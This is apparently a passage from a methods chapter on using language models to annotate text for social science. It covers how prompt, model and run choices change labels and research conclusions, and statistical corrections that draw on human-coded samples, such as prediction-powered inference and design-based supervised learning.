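In a large collection, random variation between runs mostly cancels out. If 2,500 of the 50,000 posts are equally likely to be labelled "opposes" or not, the number given that label will typically vary by about 25 from run to run, which is 0.05% of the collection. A new wording can change the result more because it can push all the borderline posts the same way. If one wording puts all 2,500 under "opposes" and another puts none there, the two estimates of opposition differ by five percentage points. Repeating the run with the original wording would not reveal this difference.

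In *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024), Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg proposed a way to check how stable labels are across repeated runs and changes in the prompt. They treat each run as a separate coder and calculate Krippendorff's alpha across the runs, using either the same prompt each time or automatically generated paraphrases of it. A low score suggests that the labels depend on incidental wording, but labels with a high score can still be wrong because the score measures only consistency.

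The prompt also determines how many texts the model labels at once, and models differ in how many they can label together without losing accuracy. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs by classifying one text at a time*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight models label 3,962 of the tweets that Gilardi and colleagues had used, in batches of one to 1,000. Six of the models lost less than two points of accuracy with batches of up to 100, which cut costs by more than 80%. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points with the largest batches, partly because many of their answers were unreadable.

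Models can also disagree even if they are equally accurate. Two models that each answer 70% of questions correctly might disagree on none of them, if they make the same mistakes, or on 60%, if they get different questions wrong. Yang and Wang compared models on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Any two models with accuracy above 60% gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions.

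Yang and Wang also found that such disagreement could reverse a published result. Rozenas and Stukal had reported in 2019 that Russian state television linked Russian officials to good economic news more than to bad, by about 24 percentage points in data that crowd workers had labelled. Yang and Wang gave the same news fragments to eight models at temperature zero. Labels from two versions of GPT-OSS reproduced the finding, but labels from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B linked officials more to bad news. Gemma and the larger GPT-OSS disagreed on half of the fragments, too many to be explained by a few borderline cases. The crowd workers may have made mistakes too, but at least one of the two groups of models must be wrong.

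### Wrong conclusions across 2,361 hypotheses

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how common reversed findings are across many kinds of study. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including party manifestos, tweets and survey answers. For each task they wrote or borrowed five to seven prompts and ran them on 18 models at temperature zero, which produced 13 million labels.

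They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each of which compared two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For every hypothesis they ran a regression with the human labels and another with each configuration's labels, about 1.4 million regressions in all. They took the human-label result as the truth and counted three kinds of wrong conclusion:

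- a false positive, if only the model's labels gave a statistically significant difference
- a miss, if only the human labels did
- a sign error, if both differences were significant but in opposite directions

Their overall risk measure is

risk = (false-positive rate + miss rate + sign-error rate) / 2.

The false-positive rate covers hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the other two rates cover the rest. Dividing by two gives both groups equal weight, so the risk is the error rate for a researcher half of whose hypotheses are true. A selection of the results:

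| | False positives | Misses | Sign errors | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| **Llama 3.2 1B** | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| **Random labels** | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. This is worse than it sounds, because purely random labels have a risk of only about 53%. The smallest Llama model was hardly better than chance. Random labels produced far fewer false positives than GPT-4o, which had a false positive rate of 26%. Errors unrelated to the groups rarely create a difference between them, so this rate suggests that many of GPT-4o's errors were differential. Baumann and colleagues also simulated labels with random errors, and on several tasks the real models did worse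 than simulated labels with the same F1.

Even highly accurate configurations could lead to wrong conclusions. On one essay-coding task, a configuration with an F1 of 0.93 had a 50% risk of doing so. The risk also varied by task, from about 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some configurations on ideology and framing. When GPT-4o's labels did lead to the right conclusion, the estimated difference was off from the human-label estimate by about 40% on average, and was within 10% of it in only 2.7% of cases.

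These figures are for a researcher who picks a reasonable configuration and sticks with it. Someone who tries many and reports the most convenient one can reach wrong conclusions far more often. At least one configuration produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses that showed none under the human labels. Choosing a configuration could also hide 98.1% of the significant differences found with human labels and reverse 68.3% of them. Even with only the seven best models, at least one configuration gave a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no significant difference under the human labels.

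These rates are high partly because each task had at least 90 combinations of model and prompt. If each combination had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one among 90 would be 99%. The 94.4% therefore shows that a significance test does little to protect readers from selective reporting, but it doesn't mean that a typical configuration is that unreliable. McLaren and colleagues cite this work as showing that minor paraphrases alone can make virtually any hypothesis significant, but the 94.4% comes from switching models as well as prompts.

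The models, which included GPT-4o and the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, date from 2024 and 2025. Larger models had lower risk, but the gains diminished with size. Llama's risk fell by about 14 percentage points between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but by only five between 8 billion and 70 billion. Models available in late 2026 are much more capable, so their risk may well be below 31%. Nakamura and colleagues tested models as recent as GPT-5.5, but they measured agreement with human coders, not how often the labels led to false conclusions.

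### Objections to the 31% figure

In the essay *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card accepts that results vary widely between configurations but questions the error rates, partly because they are calculated as if the human labels were correct. Some labels came from crowd workers, and Card suggests that a good model could be more reliable than those workers. If so, some of the conclusions counted as wrong would be right.

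Baumann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, and report that their estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the results based on human labels. But they could not check for disagreement in more than a dozen of the tasks, which had only one label per text.

Card also objects to the hypotheses that Baumann and colleagues tested. Only 48% of them used information from the original datasets, such as the author's party or sex. The others split the texts by features such as length or whether they contained a particular word. Few researchers would have a reason to test many of these, and the word that defines the groups can also affect how the model labels the texts. If a model tends to label any tweet that mentions Trump as a complaint, splitting the tweets by whether they mention Trump puts most of those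 errors in one group. The artificial hypotheses may therefore have made differential error look more common than it is in published research, although some real studies do compare texts by keyword.

Card would have liked the study to make more use of hypotheses that compare random groups of texts. Any significant difference between such groups must be a false positive, so Card considers this an ideal test of how prone models are to producing them. The test would probably reveal little, however, because a model's errors wouldn't differ systematically between random groups. Even a badly biased model would produce false positives only about 5% of the time.

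Card's objection to the significance threshold is stronger. A difference of 2.0 standard errors is significant at the usual 5% level and a difference of 1.9 isn't, so two nearly identical estimates can lead to opposite conclusions. When the human-label result was close to the threshold, the false-positive rate approached 70%. Card attributes this mainly to the fixed cut-off, which would cause the same problem with any second set of labels, including one from other people. Card adds that almost any two groups of texts differ slightly, so some "false positives" may be real differences that the human labels were too noisy to detect. A study of large, well-known differences with good models would probably find far fewer errors.

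None of these objections affects the spread between configurations, because measuring it doesn't require a correct answer. Of the hypotheses with a significant difference under the human labels, 96.2% had at least one configuration that found a significant difference in the same direction, and 68.3% had at least one that found a significant difference in the opposite direction. At least 64% therefore had both. When two configurations find significant differences in opposite directions, at least one is wrong, and their estimates are too far apart to be similar results that fell on either side of the significance threshold. Weak models probably account for many of these reversals, since the seven best models reversed only 4% to 6% of significant differences on average.

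### What happens to published findings

Rerunning published analyses avoids the problem of artificial hypotheses. Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu (2025) did this for 14 political science papers, replacing the original labels with labels from 15 models. Yang (2025) reported that the new labels often changed the papers' conclusions. According to a companion note, *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, 37% of the new estimates differed from the original in sign or significance.

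The 37% is close to Baumann and colleagues' 31%, but the two figures aren't the same measure because the 37% doesn't weight null hypotheses and real differences equally. Journals mostly publish significant findings, so many of the changes may be losses of significance. The threshold problem also remains, and some of the original labels came from trained classifiers rather than people.

Agreement between the models was only moderate, with alphas from 0.16 to 0.69, and their agreement with the original labels was lower, at 0.12 to 0.41. According to the notes, the standard deviation of the estimates was 1.9 times their mean. A few extreme values can inflate a standard deviation, and Card describes a figure from the paper in which most estimates are close to each other but some are extreme outliers. Replacing one good model with another may therefore change a typical estimate much less than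 that ratio implies. The better models had at least 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026) found more stable results in economics. They used language models to code messages that participants wrote in experiments from three published articles. The model labels matched those of new research assistants at least as closely as the assistants' labels matched the original ones. The model labels also largely reproduced the articles' qualitative conclusions, but in some cases agreement was poor or a statistical result failed to replicate.

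Newer models can still disagree sharply when the concept is speculative. Economists who study AI's effect on jobs often ask a language model to score how far AI could take over or speed up the tasks in each occupation. They then check whether employment or pay changed more in high-scoring occupations. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, applied the most widely used scoring rules to the same tasks with three frontier models. The highest average score was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%.

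Models can differ in their average scores without changing a study's conclusion. If one model gave every occupation 3.6 times another's score, the estimated effect per point would be 3.6 times smaller, but its sign and statistical significance would stay the same. Yin and colleagues found a more serious problem when they compared changes over time in groups more and less exposed to AI. Their estimates for individuals varied 2.4-fold depending on the model, and for counties, a significant negative effect became an insignificant positive one. Rescaling the scores can't reverse a sign, so the models must have disagreed about which occupations are more exposed. The two county estimates may still be compatible, because the confidence interval around an insignificant positive effect can extend well below zero. Human reference labels can't easily settle which model is right, because the scores concern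 what AI could do, and people disagree about that too.

### Why ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow

An ordinary confidence interval covers only sampling error. If every label came from one model and one prompt, the interval doesn't include how much the results would vary with a different model or prompt. For example, an unusually strict grader is strict throughout, so its strictness can't be detected from the spread of its labels.

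Messing calls the combined uncertainty "total evaluation error". To estimate it, a researcher takes a small set of items and labels them with every combination of several prompts and models, running each combination more than once. A statistical model then divides the variation in the labels among its sources. In simplified form, the variance of the average is

item variance / N + prompt variance / V + grader variance / M + interactions + run variance / (N × V × M × R)

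where N is the number of items, V the number of prompt wordings, M the number of graders and R the number of runs per combination. The interactions cover cases such as a wording that affects only one grader. More items reduce the first term but not the second or third.

Suppose that graders mark 10% of a chatbot's answers as harmful on average, and that individual graders' rates vary around this with a standard deviation of three percentage points. Leaving out the prompt and the interactions, the standard errors are:

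| Answers | Graders | Standard error from the choice of answers (points) | Standard error including the choice of grader (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000** | 1 | 0.95 | 3.1 |
| **10,000** | 1 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| **1,000** | 3 | 0.95 | 2.0 |

Collecting ten times as many answers makes the ordinary confidence interval a third as wide but barely reduces the real uncertainty. Adding two graders reduces the real uncertainty by more than a third.

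Messing applied the method to the safety benchmark AILuminate, using 141 answers from four chatbots, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Three graders marked each answer with five versions of the prompt. Differences between the graders' overall rates accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. The other large sources were:

- differences between answers within a hazard category (20.8%)
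- graders disagreeing about particular answers (16.7%)
- wordings that affected the graders differently (12.4%)

These percentages describe the benchmark's average score, not the reliability of a single label. Repeated runs changed individual labels, but this random variation nearly disappeared once Messing averaged over all the answers, prompts and graders. It therefore matters more to a researcher filtering individual posts than to one estimating an overall rate. The grader share is imprecise because it comes from only three graders, but the three grader-related sources together still contributed between 68% and 83% of the variance when Messing left out one grader at a time.

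In the safety data, using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running all five prompts eight times with every grader would cost 120 times as much as using one grader and one prompt once, and would reduce the standard error by only about another 5%. Across the safety data and a second application on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so correct confidence intervals would be roughly two to three times as wide.

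Messing then tested ordinary intervals on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Three language models rated the answers in 4,676 of these comparisons, each using five prompt wordings. A 95% interval based on one model and one wording should contain the true value 95% of the time. Intervals from 100 comparisons came reasonably close to that rate, but intervals from 2,000 contained the true value only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed them around the average for that model and wording.

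The "true value" in this test was the average over all 15 combinations of model and wording, not the human votes. The 78% therefore measures how badly one combination represents all 15. The three models could also share a bias that averaging wouldn't remove. Averaging did bring the ratings closer to the human votes. When the models scored each answer from 1 to 5, agreement rose from 67.0% for a single model to 72.5% for the average. When they picked the better answer directly, it rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

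Ignoring this variation also rewards developers who test repeatedly and publish selectively. Messing cites Llama 4, whose developer tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the best score. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by noise, the highest score will be about two standard deviations above the average. In Messing's data, that gap would be 56 rating points with one grader and one prompt, but 32 with three graders and five prompts.

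### Why prompts matter little on average and a lot in some studies

In the safety data, prompt wording explained almost none of the variance. Prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the variation that Baumann and colleagues could explain, and Yang reports that changing the prompt's format had only a small effect. But in Fang and colleagues' example with study goals, rewriting a prompt turned poor agreement into good agreement, and Messing cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone changed accuracy by 76 points. These results are compatible for several reasons.

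Effects in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If a new wording raises one grader's count of harmful answers by four points and lowers another's by four, its average effect is zero, but the count in a study that uses only one of those graders still shifts by four points. This is why wording alone contributed so little in the safety data, while the combination of wording and grader contributed 12.4%. McLaren and colleagues found the same pattern in political texts, where telling a model to adopt a role or to reason step by step improved the labels for some combinations of model and task and worsened them for others.

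Baumann and colleagues' figure of less than 1% also doesn't measure the effect of paraphrasing, because their analysis recorded only whether a prompt included worked examples and whether it was detailed or brief. The analysis included accuracy as a separate predictor, so if a better prompt worked by making the labels more accurate, the effect was attributed to accuracy rather than to the prompt. All the predictors together explained only 15% of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong. They also report that small changes in wording could change a model's performance considerably.

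Some prompt changes that look like rewording alter the task. Fang and colleagues' revisions clarified what the score should exclude, so the model was applying a different rule by the end. Messing deliberately compared only prompts with the same rule and answer format. Nakamura and colleagues found that, once the codebook was clear, techniques such as assigning the model a role added little compared with explicit classification rules.

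A single faulty prompt can also dominate the results. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt, and the wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the models gave longer replies, many of which the software cut off. Messing excluded this wording, but including it and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance to 70%. Reading a few dozen raw outputs would expose such a fault, whereas the accuracy score alone would wrongly suggest that the models knew less.

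How much the prompt matters also depends on the texts. Nakamura and colleagues found that, for most models, small changes to the prompt altered labels more often on texts that had divided the human coders. The choice among sensible prompts may therefore make little difference for a collection of clear statements but more for one full of hints and sarcasm. Baumann and colleagues found no relationship between human agreement and the risk of a wrong conclusion, but they had removed the texts on which coders disagreed. As a result, many of their tasks had a perfect alpha of 1, which would have made a relationship very hard to detect.

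For a researcher with a limited budget, these results favour trying a second capable model before a fifth paraphrase of the prompt. They also favour testing each wording on every model being considered, because a prompt that is stable on one model may be unstable on another.

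## Correcting results with a human-coded sample

Running several models and prompts shows how much a result can vary, but not which version is right. To find that out, a researcher needs people to code a random sample of the items. Comparing their codes with the model's labels shows how far off the labels are on average, and the researcher can then remove that error from the result for the whole collection.

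Suppose a model labels 100,000 posts and marks 28% of them positive. People then code a random 500 of the same posts:

| | Model: positive | Model: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: positive** | 95 | 15 | 110 |
| **Human: negative** | 40 | 350 | 390 |
| **Total** | 135 | 365 | 500 |

In this sample the humans find 22% positive and the model finds 27%. False positives make up 8% of the posts and misses 3%, so the model overstates the share by five percentage points. Taking five points off the figure for the whole collection gives 23%:

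corrected share = model's share in all items + (human share − model's share in the coded sample)

= 28% + (22% − 27%) = 23%

Survey statisticians have long known this as the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, for use with any machine-learning model. The method assumes nothing about the kind of errors the model makes, but it does assume that the coded posts are a random sample of the collection and that the model's labels don't depend on the human codes. The correction therefore needs posts that nobody used to tune the prompt.

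The standard error of the corrected share is

√(variance of the gaps / human-coded items + variance of the model's labels / all items)

The gap is −1 for a false positive, +1 for a miss and 0 when the labels match. Its variance is 0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05², or 0.1075. The variance of the human labels themselves is 0.22 × 0.78, or 0.1716, which is why the corrected estimate is more precise than one from the human codes alone:

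| | Estimate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model labels alone** | 28% | 0.14 | 27.7% to 28.3% |
| **Human codes alone** | 22% | 1.85 | 18.4% to 25.6% |
| **Corrected** | 23% | 1.47 | 20.1% to 25.9% |

Without the model, people would have to code about 790 posts to get the same precision, so the model's labels add as much precision as about 290 more human codes. Having the model label another million posts would barely improve precision. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that once the collection is large, the uncertainty depends almost entirely on the variance of the gaps and the number of human codes.

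### How much weight to give the model

The correction can also make an estimate less precise. For example, if only 2% of posts are positive and the model has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%, false positives make up nearly 10% of all posts. The differences between the model's labels and the human labels then vary far more than the human labels themselves, so the corrected estimate has more than twice the standard error of an estimate from the human labels alone.

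*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the model's labels a weight, λ:

corrected share = human share + λ × (model's share in all items − model's share in the coded sample)

A weight of 1 gives the difference estimator, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the best weight for yes/no labels from a model grader. If the collection is much larger than the coded sample, it is approximately

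λ = true share × (recall − share marked positive) / (share marked positive × share marked negative)

With the figures from the 500 posts, λ is 0.66. The estimate becomes 22.7%, and its standard error falls to 1.3 percentage points, about the same as if humans had coded 1,000 posts.

A simpler calculation gives the same number. Human coders found 95 positives among the 135 posts that the model marked positive (70.4%) and 15 among the 365 that it marked negative (4.1%). The model marked 28% of the whole collection positive and 72% negative, so the estimated share of positive posts is 0.704 × 28% + 0.041 × 72% = 22.7%.

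With the best weight and a very large collection, n human codes give as much precision as n / (1 − r²) human codes would on their own, where r is the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) also notes that the best weight is closely related to this correlation.

| Correlation between model and human labels | What 500 human codes are worth |
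|---|---|
| **0.3** | 550 |
| **0.5** | 670 |
| **0.7** | 980 |
| **0.9** | 2,630 |

For yes/no labels, the correlation r between the model's labels and the human labels is close to Cohen's kappa when the model and the humans mark similar shares positive. Accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model's labels add to the human-coded sample. The model in the 2% example is right about 90% of the time, but its r is only about 0.31, so its labels add the equivalent of about 50 human codes to the original 500.

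The researcher has to estimate λ from the same small sample, which reduces precision somewhat. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, the weighted correction gives a more precise estimate than the human codes alone only if r is above about 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.21 for 25 human codes and 0.10 for 100, and most usable models should exceed it.

### Correcting with recall and specificity

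An older approach uses the model's error rates to work back from the observed share to the true one:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the 500 posts, recall is 95/110, or 86.4%, and specificity is 350/390, or 89.7%. The formula corrects the model's 28% to 23.3%, close to the other estimates. But its standard error is about 1.8 points, barely smaller than it would be without the model, because dividing by 0.76 magnifies any error in the estimated rates.

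If the researcher knew both rates exactly, the standard error would be only 0.2 points. Borrowing the rates from a published validation study instead of coding a sample by hand can therefore give a precise but wrong result. Suppose the study reported the same recall but a specificity of 95%, which is off by five points. The formula would then give 28.3%, with a very narrow interval, and this result would also be off by five points.

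Borrowed error rates give misleading corrections whenever the new items are harder or easier to classify than the old ones, or the prompt or model has changed. They also do so when one pair of rates is applied to groups with different errors, as when Fiedler's correction widened a false gap between two chatbots to 33 points. Sometimes a mismatch produces an impossible result. If the model marks 8% of a new collection positive, a borrowed specificity of 89.7% makes the corrected share negative, because it implies that the model wrongly marks 10.3% of negative items as positive.

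The formula is still useful when people can't code a random sample of the collection, for instance because the only coded items come from an older collection with a different share of positives. The difference estimator would apply the older collection's average gap between human and model labels, but that gap changes with the share of positives. The model's recall and specificity may be the same in both collections, though the researcher has to argue that they are.

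### Correcting a regression

Most studies compare groups or estimate a relationship, so the correction has to remove errors that differ between groups. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, give a simple procedure for labels used as the outcome. The researcher regresses the model's labels on the explanatory variables in the large collection, then regresses the model's errors (model label minus human label) on the same variables in the human-coded sample. Subtracting the second set of coefficients from the first gives the corrected result.

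In the earlier example, two parties both attack an opponent in 20% of their speeches, but the model's labels give 25% and 21%. If people code 250 speeches from each party and the sample matches the true error rates, it will show that the model overstates party A's share by five points and party B's by one. Subtracting these errors reduces the estimated gap from four points to zero. The 95% interval extends about 5.3 points either side of zero, compared with 7.0 using the human codes alone. It is much wider than the uncorrected interval of 2.8 to 5.2 points for 10,000 speeches per party, but it includes the true gap of zero.

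Ludwig and colleagues start from the measurement a researcher would use with unlimited time and money, typically careful reading by an expert. They prove that model labels can safely replace that measurement in every possible study only if the labels match it exactly. Correction also limits the harm from choosing a convenient model or prompt, since every corrected configuration estimates the same quantity. But a researcher who computes 20 corrected estimates can still report the one that chance has pushed furthest.

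Egami and colleagues correct each item separately, so that the researcher can use the corrected values as the outcome in an ordinary regression. Their method is called design-based supervised learning, or DSL. A statistical model learns from the coded posts to predict the human label from the language model's label and other known facts, such as a post's date. To avoid overfitting, the prediction for a post always comes from a fit that left out that post's own human code. Every post then gets the value

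prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of being chosen for human coding

where the second part applies only to posts that people coded. In the example, an uncoded post that the model marked positive gets about 0.70, because people agreed with 70% of such labels. Each post had a 0.5% chance of being coded, so a coded post that people rejected gets 0.70 − 0.70/0.005, or −139.3. That value means nothing for a single post. It stands in for the errors among the roughly 200 posts that each coded one represents, and averages over the collection come out right. Poor predictions widen the interval but don't bias the result in large samples.

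DSL requires the researcher to know every item's probability of being coded by a human, and each probability has to be above zero. The probabilities can differ, so a researcher can code 10% of one party's speeches and 2% of the other's, or oversample posts that the model marked positive. The condition fails if coders pick the posts themselves. It also fails if they read only the posts marked positive, because positive posts that the model missed then have no chance of selection.

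The same correction works for evaluations of AI systems. *LUCID* (2026) applies it to model graders that judge the steps in another model's reasoning, using experts' judgements as the human codes.

### Letting the model's confidence guide the coders

Researchers can learn more from human coding if they focus it on the items the model is more likely to have mislabeled. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to do this called confidence-driven inference. Researchers prompt the language model for its confidence in each label, then have people code more of the items with low confidence. They weight the human codes to correct for the uneven selection and adjust how much the estimate relies on the model. In tests on politeness, stance and media bias, the method reduced the number of human codes needed by more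 than 25%.

Baumann and colleagues used a version that keeps the selection valid. A program learns to predict the language model's errors from its labels and stated confidence, and items with a higher predicted error are more likely to go to a person. But 10% of the selection is made uniformly at random from the whole collection, so even the item with the most confident label has some chance of being checked. If researchers coded only the 500 least confident items, the others would have no chance of being selected.

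The saving depends on a model's stated confidence indicating how likely its labels are to be right. In Gligorić and colleagues' tests, more confident labels were more often right. That won't hold for every concept. The models that Casanova and colleagues tested were, on average, about as confident when they had the wrong definition of toxicity as when they had the right one.

### Whether correction beats the human codes alone

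A researcher who has already paid for 500 human codes could analyse those alone instead of using them to correct the model's results. Findings differ across studies that compare the two options.

Correction worked well in simulations by Ludwig and colleagues, which used 10,000 bills from the US Congress that trained coders had sorted into 20 policy areas. Each simulation drew 5,000 bills and used the human labels for only 250 of them. Four models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5-mini, labelled the bills with various prompts. The uncorrected regressions were often badly biased, while the corrected ones were nearly unbiased and had 95% intervals that contained the right answer about 95% of the time. On average, the corrected estimates were closer to the right answer than estimates from the human codes alone, for every combination of topic, explanatory variable, model and prompt. Results were similar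 with 125 human codes.

Baumann and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with their 37 labelling tasks. They compared 21 remedies, built from three choices:

- People coded items chosen at random, those with the lowest stated confidence, or those with the highest predicted error.
- The analysis used the human codes alone, put them in place of the model's labels for those items, or applied a correction (DSL or confidence-driven inference).
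- Where the analysis used a model's labels, the model was a random one, GPT-4o, or the one that agreed best with the human codes.

Replacing some of the model's labels with human codes hardly helped, and false-positive rates were still 30% to 38%. A small sample of human codes changes too few labels to affect the estimate much. Among the 100,000 posts, for example, replacing 500 labels would move the estimate only from 28% to 27.98%. Confidence-driven inference reduced false positives to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human codes, and DSL also reduced them considerably. But the corrected analyses missed real differences more often than simple replacement did, by up to 60 percentage points.

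On average, using the human codes alone worked best. With 1,000 of them, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, compared with 31% for the best models without any human codes. Choosing the model that agreed most with the human codes, rather than always using GPT-4o, lowered the risk by about four percentage points.

Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu's replications of 14 political science papers also cast doubt on correction. According to a passage Dallas Card quotes in *Language Model Hacking*, DSL helped most studies only with "around 800 to 1,000" human codes. Yang put the number needed at 600 to 1,000 or more, because corrected estimates often had larger standard errors.

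Card found both results surprising. In theory, DSL should tend to do better than the human codes alone, and Card wondered whether a few bad cases had distorted Baumann and colleagues' average. Card suspected that the study of the 14 papers had made the wrong comparison. It measured how much standard errors grew relative to the uncorrected estimates, whose small standard errors ignore the bias. Card would compare the corrected estimates' standard errors with those from the human codes alone.

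Card's objection is right, and it also applies to the 60-point rise in misses. In the example with 100,000 posts, correction makes the standard error ten times larger, but the uncorrected interval is far from the human estimate. A threshold near 1,000 is still plausible for judging which estimate will be closer to the truth. When the model's bias is five points, as in the example, the corrected estimate has the smaller expected error once people have coded about 43 posts. If the model made as many errors but they nearly cancelled, leaving a bias of one point, people would have to code about 1,100. Researchers need human codes to tell which case applies.

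*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports both situations in real studies. In one, the uncorrected model labels reversed the sign of the coefficient for Republicans, and DSL restored the correct sign for every model. But the corrected intervals were wide, and came close to those from a fully human-coded dataset only when people had coded about half of it. In another study, about threats in news articles, the best models' uncorrected labels already gave nearly the right coefficient. However, a researcher with human codes for 10% or 20% of the articles could have confirmed only the accuracy of the labels, not that of the coefficient.

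Rare categories are one likely reason the human codes alone did better in Baumann and colleagues' tests. They split tasks with many categories into yes/no comparisons, up to 48 for a single survey question, so many of the categories must have been rare. With 100 human codes and a category that covers 2% of items, DSL has about two positive examples to learn from.

Their datasets were also small, with at most 10,000 items and often fewer than 2,000. At a correlation of 0.7, 1,000 human codes are worth nearly 2,000 if the collection is huge, but only about 1,300 if it has 2,000 items in total. Neither explanation fully accounts for the results, because each would still leave a small gain. They haven't published a breakdown that would test either explanation.

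*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) gives some support to Card's suspicion about outliers. DSL generally had lower error than both prediction-powered inference and the human codes alone, but on one misinformation dataset it did worse than both at every sample size. The study ruled out several technical causes and found no obvious feature of the dataset that would have predicted the failure. Dividing by small probabilities may have made the estimates unstable.

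Newer models don't settle the matter either. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, compared the methods on three datasets, one of them 4,271 protest events in the United States. They estimated how event types varied by year and region, with 450 human codes. The table gives the typical error of the regression coefficients, in percentage points:

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3-32B |
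|---|---|---|---|
| **Human codes alone** | 5.19 | 5.19 | 5.19 |
| **Model labels, uncorrected** | 3.98 | 3.47 | 3.41 |
| **Difference estimator** | 5.21 | 5.34 | 5.40 |
| **DSL** | 4.26 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The difference estimator, which gives the model full weight, was slightly worse than the human codes alone. DSL, which learns how far to rely on the model, was clearly better than the human codes alone. The uncorrected labels had the smallest error because their bias here was smaller than the sampling error of 450 human codes. This result doesn't justify leaving labels uncorrected in general, since on sentences from news articles DSL reduced the error of Qwen3-32B's labels from 12.27 points to 11.51.

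In other applications the model adds little. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, used a language model to predict people's answers to 68 survey questions. The variance left after the best use of the predictions ranged from 0.024 to 0.239, so some questions needed about ten times as many human answers as others to reach the same precision. For some questions, the best weight on the model's predictions was zero. Combining the predictions with a method that directed effort to the harder questions reduced the number of human answers needed by at most 6.9%.

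### Keeping the model's probabilities

A hard label doesn't record the probability the model gave it. A model produces the same label whether it gives "opposes" a probability of 51% or 99%, but people are more likely to disagree with the label at 51%. Wang and Li asked each model to give every category a probability, then compared those probabilities with the hard labels derived from them.

Using probabilities instead of hard labels reduced the error of the corrected estimates in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 3.4% to 20.8% with the difference estimator and by 0.6% to 4.1% with DSL. The gain with DSL is smaller because DSL already estimates how often each hard label is right. With probabilities, DSL had lower error than the human codes alone in all nine combinations. Without correction, probabilities reduced error in only five, so researchers shouldn't treat them as better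 measurements by themselves. Probabilities cost almost nothing to collect, so even the smaller gain is worth having.

### Correcting with imperfect human codes

All these corrections assume the human codes are right. If coders miss sarcastic opposition, the correction moves the result towards their mistake. Many projects therefore have an expert review some of the coded items, but too few to give precise results on their own.

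Chew and Williams (2026) apply the DSL correction twice in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. An expert's decisions first correct the ordinary coders' labels, and the corrected labels then correct the model's. In one set of simulations, two people coded about 10% of 50,000 items, and an expert reviewed between 10% and 25% of those. When the coders' labels were informative, the error was 10% to 17% lower than with the expert's labels alone, a reduction that would otherwise require roughly 23% to 45% more expert reviews.

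The method assumes that the expert is right, or at least that the study aims to measure what the expert would decide. The expert also has to review a random sample of the items on which the coders agree, because two coders can make the same mistake. Teams often send the expert only the items on which the coders disagree.

### Several models and no human codes

Egami and Shin propose combining at least three imperfect sets of labels, for example from different language models, when trustworthy human codes are unavailable. The pattern of agreement among the labels contains information about their error rates, even without a correct answer to compare them with. Three yes/no labels can form eight combinations, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are the true share of yes cases and the recall and specificity of each of the three models. With two models, there would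 be only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

This calculation works only if the models' errors are independent given the true label. Among posts that truly oppose the charge, for example, a miss by one model must not make a miss by another more likely. Sarcasm would break this assumption because it tends to cause errors in several models at once. Egami and Shin relax the assumption by requiring independence only among posts with the same true label and similar observed features, such as length, difficulty and a numerical summary of the text. Shared errors on sarcastic posts are not a problem if those features capture sarcasm, but otherwise the method can treat a shared error as the true label.

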